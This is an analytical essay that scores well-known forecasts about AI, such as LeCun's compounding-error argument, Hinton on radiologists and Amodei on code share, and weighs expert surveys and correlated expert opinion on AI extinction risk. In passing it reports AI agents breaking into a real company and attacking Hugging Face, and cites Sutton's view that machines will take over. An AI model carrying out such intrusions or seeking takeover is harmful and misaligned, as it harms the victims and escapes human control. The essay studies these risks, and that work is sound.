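A fair scorer starts with the forecaster's exact words and their date, then decides what would have refuted the forecast, ideally before looking at what happened. Otherwise the scorer can easily read a friend's failed forecast generously and an opponent's literally.

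If the forecaster gave a probability, the scorer can go further. The Brier score, which meteorologists use, is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that never happened scores 0.81, while someone who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36. The forecasts below came without probabilities, so they allow only a rough verdict.

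| Forecaster | Forecast | What would refute it | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dissenters** | | | |
| Ng, 2016 | Worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Unclear | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | A text-trained model that knows this | Wrong |
| LeCun, July 2023 | Errors accumulate, so long answers from language models go wrong | Models that often finish long tasks | Wrong as a practical limit so far |
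| LeCun, October 2023 | More size and data won't fix the models' weak reasoning and planning | A fix from size and data alone | Disputed |
| Ng, December 2023 | If AI exposes software flaws more easily, defenders have the advantage | Attackers gaining more than defenders | Open |
| Ng, December 2023 | Cheap, plentiful new cures will probably come before terrorists' AI-made bioweapons | The weapons coming first | Open |
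| **Converts and allies** | | | |
| Musk, November 2014 | Something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, ten at most | Ten quiet years | Wrong, though vague |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outdo radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | Radiologists still being better at the job | Wrong |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People might misuse GPT-2 if the full model were released | Release without much misuse | Not borne out |
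| Hinton, May 2023 | AI will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | No such AI by 2043 | Open |
| Bengio, June 2023 | Current AI is nowhere near an existential threat, but later AI could be | A catastrophe from the AI of 2023 | First half correct |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | A lower share in September 2025 | Wrong |

These forecasts are famous, and people remember a forecast best when it fails spectacularly, so the table can show what kinds of mistakes each side has made but not how often it makes them. On a simple count, the converts and their allies have the worse record, but they also made more claims that can be checked, since none of the dissenters' forecasts here has a deadline.

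### The object on the table

LeCun made the boldest of these forecasts on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He argued that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. An object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but he believed that no text explains this. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never gonna learn about this".

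It took about a year to prove him wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) lists the forecast among the sceptics' failures and notes that GPT-4 handles such questions easily. A strict scorer might object that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well, but people also got the right answer from its text-only predecessor. (The question is no longer a clean test, because transcripts of the podcast are themselves text that explains what happens to the object.)

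LeCun used the example of an object on a moving table to illustrate a broader claim, that no machine can become intelligent from text alone, and one bad example doesn't refute that. A model may know that the object moves with the table and still be useless at clearing the table. But he chose the example himself because it seemed safe, and he badly underestimated how much physics ordinary writing contains. He has since said, in a published conversation with Manyika, that he found it surprising that a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

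### The argument that errors accumulate

LeCun's best-known technical argument against language models fits in one line. He presented it in a keynote at MIT in July 2023, according to a listener's notes on LeCun's talk, and LeCun (2024) repeated it on a slide for a lecture in Washington state, which declared such models "doomed". A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

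$$(1 - e)^n$$

If *e* is 1 percent, an answer of 500 tokens, or about a page, stays correct with probability 0.99 to the power of 500, which is about 0.7 percent. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 percent | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 percent | 99% | 95% | 37% |

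Better training can lower *e*, but any fixed error rate ruins a long enough answer. LeCun concluded on his slide that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, where Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself.

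Dropping the assumption about recovery changes the result most. Suppose that a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each token, but that once it is off course it gets back with probability *r* at each token. In the long run, the share of the time it spends on course is

$$\frac{r}{e + r}$$

With *e* at 1 percent and a made-up *r* of 10 percent, the model has about a 91 percent chance of being on course at token 500, instead of 0.7 percent. Models can recover like this when they can check their work, for example by running a program they wrote and rewriting it if it crashes. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas with the results of models that have a strict automatic checker.

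Errors aren't spread evenly, either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk, such as the one that settles which method a proof will use. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the probability of a correct answer becomes

$$(1 - e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 25 of the 500 tokens are key and have the 1 percent error rate, while the rest are wrong once in 100,000 times, the answer is correct about 77 percent of the time. This helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If every page adds another 25 key tokens, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, but at a slower rate.

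### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how the error rate changes over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is an error in carrying out the steps.

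Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers and inserted errors at different rates. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum reply, explains how this can happen: a language model calculates each new token from the text so far, including its own mistakes. It can detect and correct a mistake there, but it can also make more like it.

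For these models, then, LeCun's formula was too optimistic. Larger models lasted for more turns, but they still tended to follow one mistake with another. "Thinking" models, which developers have trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, did much better, and earlier mistakes didn't lead them to make more. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in a single turn, while its thinking version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

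Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks ten times longer. The formula that seemed to show language models would fail therefore also explains how they could improve so quickly on long tasks.

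LeCun's argument still has defenders. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes it, counting an error only when the model commits to a meaning from which it can't recover the right answer. This is a much better definition than a single wrong word, but the proof assumes that such errors add up, so it can't show how often real models make them. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that a long unbroken run must eventually lose direction, but that splitting the work into segments with resets prevents this. Developers can split the work this way without replacing the language model.

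### Long tasks in 2026

METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The January 2026 table in *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

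An agent writes many thousands of tokens during such a task. If each token carried a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable error, the agent would almost never finish. So LeCun's argument, though mathematically sound, failed as a forecast of what these systems could do by 2026.

Developers have changed language models much less than he thought necessary. Today's agents reason at length, use tools and check their work, and he could reply that this amounts to the "major redesign" his slide allowed for. But they still write one token at a time, and at MIT he had argued for abandoning generative models altogether.

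The time horizons also look less impressive on closer examination. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where recovering from errors is easiest because a program can check the result. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who supplied the questions rejected both results.

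### Mars, software flaws and cures

Improve the News' *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* dates Ng's comparison of AI fears with worries about overpopulation on Mars to March 2016. The joke is a poor forecast because it gives no date and nothing that would refute it. Ng presumably meant that the problem was too remote to be worth anyone's time. Ten years later, nobody has set foot on Mars, but AI agents have broken into a real company and several governments are discussing how to control such systems. The comparison looks much too relaxed about when control would become a practical problem, though it could still be right about extinction.

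Ng was more specific in his Senate statement of December 2023, arguing that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, "the advantage lies with the defender", because people repair the flaws they know about. He gave the example of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and whose flaws get fixed quickly. He made an exception for attackers with much better AI than their victims, such as a state attacking a regional bank.

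Scoring this claim requires a count of the flaws found by AI that defenders repaired before attackers used them, and no such count is available here for 2026. The AI companies' behaviour suggests that they doubt the general rule that wider access favours defenders. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But the companies may be too cautious, and Ng's exception covers some of what they fear. The July attack on Hugging Face arguably falls under that exception too, because the attackers were agents from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world.

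Ng made a better-constructed forecast in the same statement. He expected that AI would probably let rich pharmaceutical companies make many new medicines quickly and cheaply before it let a terrorist group with few resources make a dangerous organism, so the medicines would serve as an early warning. This gives readers a sequence of events to watch for, although clinical trials, which terrorists would skip, could delay the signal by years. In June 2026 Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Ng's forecast remains open because it was about attackers with few resources.

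### Radiologists, GPT-2 and missed deadlines

Hinton's worst forecast was very specific. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Radiologists are still in demand. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55 percent more than when Hinton gave his advice. He told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defense is partly fair, since radiologists now use AI widely and some programs match them at particular tasks. But his advice was about whether to train people for the whole job, which includes talking to patients and other doctors, and hospitals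 that followed it would now be short of staff.

Hinton knew what neural networks could learn to do with images, but he misjudged how a capability leads to change in the world, which also depends on regulation, liability and the parts of a job that no test covered. Extinction would require a far larger change, so his mistake is a reason to give less weight to his later warnings about how soon it might happen.

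The fears over GPT-2 are harder to score. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonations and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as a false alarm.

OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, and had admitted that it wasn't sure withholding the model was right. A precaution can be reasonable even if the harm doesn't occur. Still, little happened after the full model came out, so OpenAI had overestimated the danger from that particular model. People did later use stronger models to produce spam and fake text in bulk.

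Two other dated forecasts have failed. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote in an online comment that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He didn't define the phrase, but nothing most people would call seriously dangerous had happened by November 2024. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. So Amodei's forecast was still not true of his own company 14 months later, although the share had risen from the low single digits before February 2025.

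Hinton's defence, that he was right about the direction, would fit Amodei even better. The defence deserves some credit, because a forecaster who expects a large change a year too early is more useful than one who expects none. But anyone whose forecast fails can say it will come true eventually, so a scorer who always accepts this defence will never mark a warning wrong.

### What remains of the sceptics' claims

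LeCun still thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said of reaching it by scaling them up, "This is just not going to happen." Brown University (2026) reported in April that he sees the approach as essentially a dead end, though hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested in the hope that it will succeed.

Results in mathematics make this harder to believe. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when Epoch released the set in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

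The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the set in the meantime and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. The problems also have definite answers that a program can check, unlike most of what people use their intelligence for. In Seoul, LeCun allowed for this by making a reasonable but rather large exception for mathematics and software to his claim that AI only reproduces existing knowledge.

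Unfamiliar puzzles are a better test of whether a system can handle something it hasn't studied. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into small game-like worlds without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model scored 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Astra scored 99.9 percent when run with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

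A sceptic can point out that the lower of the two figures is the like-for-like one, and that the gap between them shows how much depends on engineering outside the model. The Foundation itself said it wasn't claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence. The result also doesn't count as a failed forecast for LeCun. When Fridman asked him in 2022 about François Chollet's test of general intelligence, the predecessor of these puzzles, he replied that it was outside his "radar screen".

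LeCun's claim of October 2023 is the hardest to judge. LeCun (2023) wrote that language models had very limited abilities in reasoning and planning, and that making them bigger and training them on more data wouldn't fix this. The experiment with the running total partly supports him, because larger models were still misled by their own mistakes, while models trained to reason were not. But the models that reason are still language models. If every improvement counts as a departure from pure scaling, no result could refute his claim. He could make it testable by naming something useful that no system built around a language model will do by, say, 2030.

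### What the records say about extinction

The dissenters' mistakes matter most for arguments that rest on AI being weak. Bender's confidence depends on the claim that language models lack any understanding that could make them dangerous, and LeCun's depends partly on the claim that they are a dead end. A reader who accepted either argument in 2023 should be less sure of it now.

We can't use mathematics scores to judge arguments about control, such as whether engineers can make a powerful machine obey, whether companies will stop if engineers can't, or whether Melanie Mitchell's layers of institutions would hold. LeCun could have been wrong about every capability in the table and still be right that people will keep such machines under control, though they would have to do so sooner than he expected.

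The converts' mistakes are mostly about how fast AI changes the world outside the laboratory. These errors count against warnings with short deadlines and somewhat support Mitchell's view that society resists rapid disruption. They have little bearing on a danger that might take decades to arrive.

Humanity's survival since 2023 is even weaker evidence about which side is right. Suppose one theory puts the risk of extinction at 15 percent over 30 years, spread evenly, and another puts it at zero. Humanity's chance of surviving the first three years is 98.4 percent under the first theory and 100 percent under the second. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 49.6 percent. If the first theory puts most of the danger in the later years, as the converts generally do, her estimate should change even less. Coxon's claim about the end of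 the decade will face a more serious test, because a theory that makes extinction likely by 2030 loses most of its credibility if people are still here in 2031.

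## Counting experts who share sources and colleagues

Goldman's second test is to count how many experts take each side, which seems to require no technical knowledge. The most popular count uses the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award. In October 2026, Alexander wrote that Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun runs a three-billion-dollar AI company and says he isn't worried. That count favors the warnings two to one, but with only three people in it, the result would reverse if either Hinton or Bengio changed his mind.

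### How the choice of group changes the count

Adding other Turing laureates makes the majority larger. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, signed the May 2023 statement, as did Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis, who won for work outside AI. Richard Sutton, who shared Barto's award, did not sign. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that machines would inevitably take over from people and that we should plan for this instead of resisting it. He is hard to classify because he isn't alarmed, like LeCun, but doesn't share LeCun's expectation that people will stay in charge.

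| Group | Take the risk seriously | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 laureates | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with Barto and Sutton | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| The same, with Hellman and Sifakis | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| The two converts and the eight best-known dissenters of 2023 | 2 | 8 |

People in the last group became part of this story because they rejected the warnings, so the group's two-to-eight split is not evidence of the balance of opinion. The five signatures have a milder selection bias, because the statement listed laureates who agreed but not those who disagreed or had never thought about it. More than 75 people have won the award, and most have no well-known view on extinction.

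Counting signatures doesn't help, because each organiser mostly reached people likely to agree. According to Goudarzi, more than 350 people signed the May statement. Seven weeks later BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it, nearly four times as many.

Lists of individual estimates usually favour people who take the risk seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures for eleven well-known people, partly from a page by the campaign group PauseAI. They range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent down to less than 0.01 percent for LeCun, with a median of about 20 percent. LeCun is the only person on the list below 10 percent. People who think the question is silly are unlikely to offer a number, so they rarely appear on these lists.

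Palisade Research's video interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees have a similar problem. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were most likely to accept. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more.

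The most extreme example comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before hearing the speakers, the audience put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 percent. AI researchers asked nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, but the slight difference in the question and the progress in AI since 2023 may also explain some of the gap.

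### Is there a quiet majority?

Christopher Manning made a claim, which Ng relayed in *Existential Risk?*, about researchers who appear on none of these lists. He said that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community was busy building useful software, did not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and believed the risks could be mitigated. Testing this claim requires asking researchers directly, because public statements leave out those who stay quiet.

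AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has done so four times. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in the autumn of 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. The group repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The figures for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

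| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 41% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

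The general question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers cover more than extinction.

The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once half of them answer 10 or higher, and the share who did so was already close to half in 2023. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers seem to have become slightly more worried, or else slightly more worried researchers chose to respond.

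Manning is right if the "loud" view is that AI will probably kill everyone. Only 26 percent of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 25 percent or more. The majority he described also sounds very much like the almost 55 percent in the 2023 survey who said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

But he is wrong if he meant that most researchers consider the danger negligible. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. The answers in Field's smaller survey were similarly mixed. A researcher can consistently think that the public misunderstands AI and that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster. Even one who puts the chance at 10 percent expects people to avoid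 the worst, so she could agree with Manning that the risks can be mitigated.

Most researchers also don't consider extinction their main worry. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent considered false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent said the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. These figures measure priorities, so they are consistent with a median risk estimate of 10 percent.

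A newer poll offers much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

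### The researchers who didn't answer

At least 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted never took part, so the survey could have missed a majority who weren't concerned about AI risk. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unconcerned researchers had left the survey unopened. In at least one documented case, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer them. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from a doomer's perspective.

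How much difference could this make? Let *w* be how many times likelier a worried researcher is to respond than an unworried one, where "worried" means giving at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome. Then

$$\frac{\text{share of respondents worried}}{\text{share of respondents not worried}} = w \times \frac{\text{share of all researchers worried}}{\text{share of all researchers not worried}}$$

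In 2023 the left side was 58 to 42, or about 1.37. If *w* was also 1.37, researchers as a whole were evenly divided. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, that would mean about 17 percent of the worried researchers answered and 13 percent of the others. A difference that small is easy to believe, and any larger difference would mean that a narrow majority of researchers were below 5 percent, which would support Manning.

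For an overwhelming majority of researchers to be unworried, the gap in response rates would have to be much larger. If four in five were unworried, *w* would have to be about 5.5, with about 43 percent of worried researchers answering and only 8 percent of the rest.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt a gap of that size. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the organisers paid participants. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often and gave higher estimates of the risk, which would bias the overall estimate downwards.

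AI Impacts' best evidence against the accusation of bias comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of a passion for AI safety, yet their median was also 5 percent. This evidence is strong, but it weakens the survey as expert testimony, because someone who has barely thought about a question and then writes 5 percent is guessing. A thousand such guesses show little more than that researchers don't dismiss the idea out of hand.

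### How the figures travel

Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. In an April 2023 newsletter post, *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?*, Melanie Mitchell traced the figure to AI Impacts' 2022 survey. She found that 162 people had answered the question, so Harris's "half of AI researchers" was 81 people.

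AI Impacts splits its respondents at random and gives each group a different version of the survey so that it can fit in more questions. A random 162 people represent the other respondents to within about 8 percentage points, so the small number is a less serious problem than it seems. The worse faults in Harris's claim are that Harris left out the words about disempowerment and used the version of the question with the higher median. The other version that year had a median of 5 percent.

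One version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and the other asked only about cases where people had lost control of AI. Every case that fits the narrower question also fits the general one, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave it a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for the general question. Mentioning a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. AI researchers seem to be making the kind of error Ng had described to the Senate.

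Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect in a related study by Karger and others. College graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower than those of other graduates. AI researchers are more used to working with numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller. But these surveys aren't precise enough for the difference between 5 and 10 percent to count as a measurement.

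### The dispute of 2016

People were already arguing over such a count seven years before the extinction statement. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025) describes a poll that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013, and that Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, objected that many of the respondents came from conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence, where one would expect to find believers.

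Etzioni published his own survey in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He asked 193 AAAI fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni concluded that 92.5 percent of these experts saw it as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

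Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", even though he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. They added that Müller and Bostrom had also polled the most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

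Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline. Etzioni's group was more distinguished than the AI Impacts sample and, with a response rate of 41 percent, probably more representative of the people he had chosen. But he had asked them about dates, so their answers didn't show whether they thought AI was dangerous. Hinton and Peter Norvig were among the respondents who let Etzioni name them, and both signed the extinction statement in 2023.

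In 2016, "more than 25 years" meant after 2041. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2042. Superintelligence is a higher standard, but the answer Etzioni read as dismissal in 2016 would look fairly ordinary today.

### What a second opinion adds

Even a perfect survey would not show how much evidence each additional opinion adds. In Goldman's example, an expert who follows another 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, adds no evidence. Two philosophers have objected that real experts seldom behave like this.

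David Coady argued in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that an expert who adopts someone else's opinion has usually chosen whom to believe, and may be good at choosing. His agreement is therefore further evidence, even though he did no research of his own. Jennifer Lackey made a related point about responsibility in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013). A person who relies on another's word normally still compares it with what she knows and is ready to drop it if the two conflict. On both accounts, shared opinions count for less than independent ones but are usually still some evidence.

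Goldman's own formula allows for this. Suppose the second expert follows the first 80 percent of the time when the claim is true, but only 60 percent when it is false, because he notices some of the mistakes. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.33. If the first expert's ratio is 3, their combined ratio is 4, compared with 9 for two independent experts with ratios of 3 each.

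When an expert breaks with people he would normally follow, his dissent moves a reader further than his agreement would have. In the same example, the expert refuses to follow them 20 percent of the time if the claim is true and 40 percent if it is false, so his refusal halves the odds that the claim is true. His agreement would have raised those odds by only a third.

For large groups, statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions *n* related ones are worth when we average them. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the effective number is

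$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between responses is only 0.1, the 1,580 responses to the 2024 survey provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and inviting a million more researchers would hardly raise that number.

Nobody has measured the real correlation between experts' errors, but it can't be close to zero. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. Thousands of people had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 and revised their views at the same time. That was a reasonable reaction to new evidence, but if they misjudged what those systems meant, they probably all erred in the same direction.

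### Two warnings and one dissent

An example with invented numbers shows how much these judgements matter. A reader starts with a 5 percent probability of extinction, or odds of 1 to 19. She hears two eminent researchers warn of it and a third deny it. Taken alone, each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the denial has a ratio of 1/3. She multiplies her odds by all three ratios and converts the result back into a probability.

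| What she assumes about the three experts | Combined ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3 | 14% |
| The second warner only repeats the first | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 5% |
| The second warner partly follows the first (ratio 1.33) | 3 × 1.33 × 1/3 = 1.33 | 6.6% |
| The warnings are independent, but the dissenter would have dissented whatever the evidence | 3 × 3 = 9 | 32% |
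| Both warners would have warned whatever the evidence, but the dissent is genuine | 1/3 | 1.7% |

The experts say the same things in every row and the headcount stays at two to one, yet her final estimate ranges from 1.7 to 32 percent. The difference comes from her opinion of how the experts formed their views, which the popular count leaves out.

### How independent are Hinton and Bengio?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have worked in the same circle for decades. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, worked alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, and wrote a famous 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature* with both of them. Their shared past helps explain why all three have such faith in neural networks, but it can't explain why Hinton and Bengio fear extinction and LeCun doesn't. The long association between Hinton and Bengio therefore seems a weaker reason to count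 their warnings as one.

The years since 2022 matter more. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same language models, and they have since signed the same statement and written together about the risks. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Bengio as saying that people had expected AI in "decades or centuries", when it might take only a few years. Hinton described much the same surprise when he left Google. Their agreement provides some check on how each interpreted the models, but none on whether the models are reliable evidence.

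Hinton's and Bengio's arguments differ. In 2023 Hinton stressed that identical copies of a digital network can instantly share whatever each one learns, which brains can't do. Bengio has put more weight on misuse and on systems that act on their own. A ratio between 1 and 3 seems fair for the second warning. If it is 2, the reader in the example ends up at 9.5 percent.

Hinton already took people who disagree with him into account in at least some of his published figures, which raises a different difficulty. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

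Some of the other people who warn of extinction have closer professional ties to one another than the converts do. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. It also quotes Thomas Larsen, who used to work there, and gives an estimate from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, another former MIRI researcher. Each may have examined the argument carefully, but they did not discover the danger separately.

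The two sceptics in the same article have little in common. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks making a pathogen is so delicate that an AI's attempt would probably fail. Xing's objection is more useful here because it concerns whether the disaster would happen and comes from a field that Hinton and Bengio don't know well.

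### And the dissenters?

The eight prominent dissenters of 2023 amount to about four independent groups. LeCun, Joelle Pineau and Kyunghyun Cho had all worked at Meta, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote as a team. Ng and Melanie Mitchell were each more or less independent.

Only some of the eight said anything that bears on the probability of extinction. The clearest were LeCun, Ng, Melanie Mitchell and, through her view of language models, Bender, one from each group. Their reasons differ and partly conflict, so the dissenters' testimony is more independent than the converts'.

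Several people also disagreed with someone they might have been expected to follow. LeCun disagreed with his former mentor Hinton, and Cho with his former supervisor Bengio. By the reasoning above, that makes their dissent somewhat more informative. But the converts also went against their own earlier opinions and the prevailing view in their field, where Etzioni's survey had shown that most leading figures thought superintelligence was far away.

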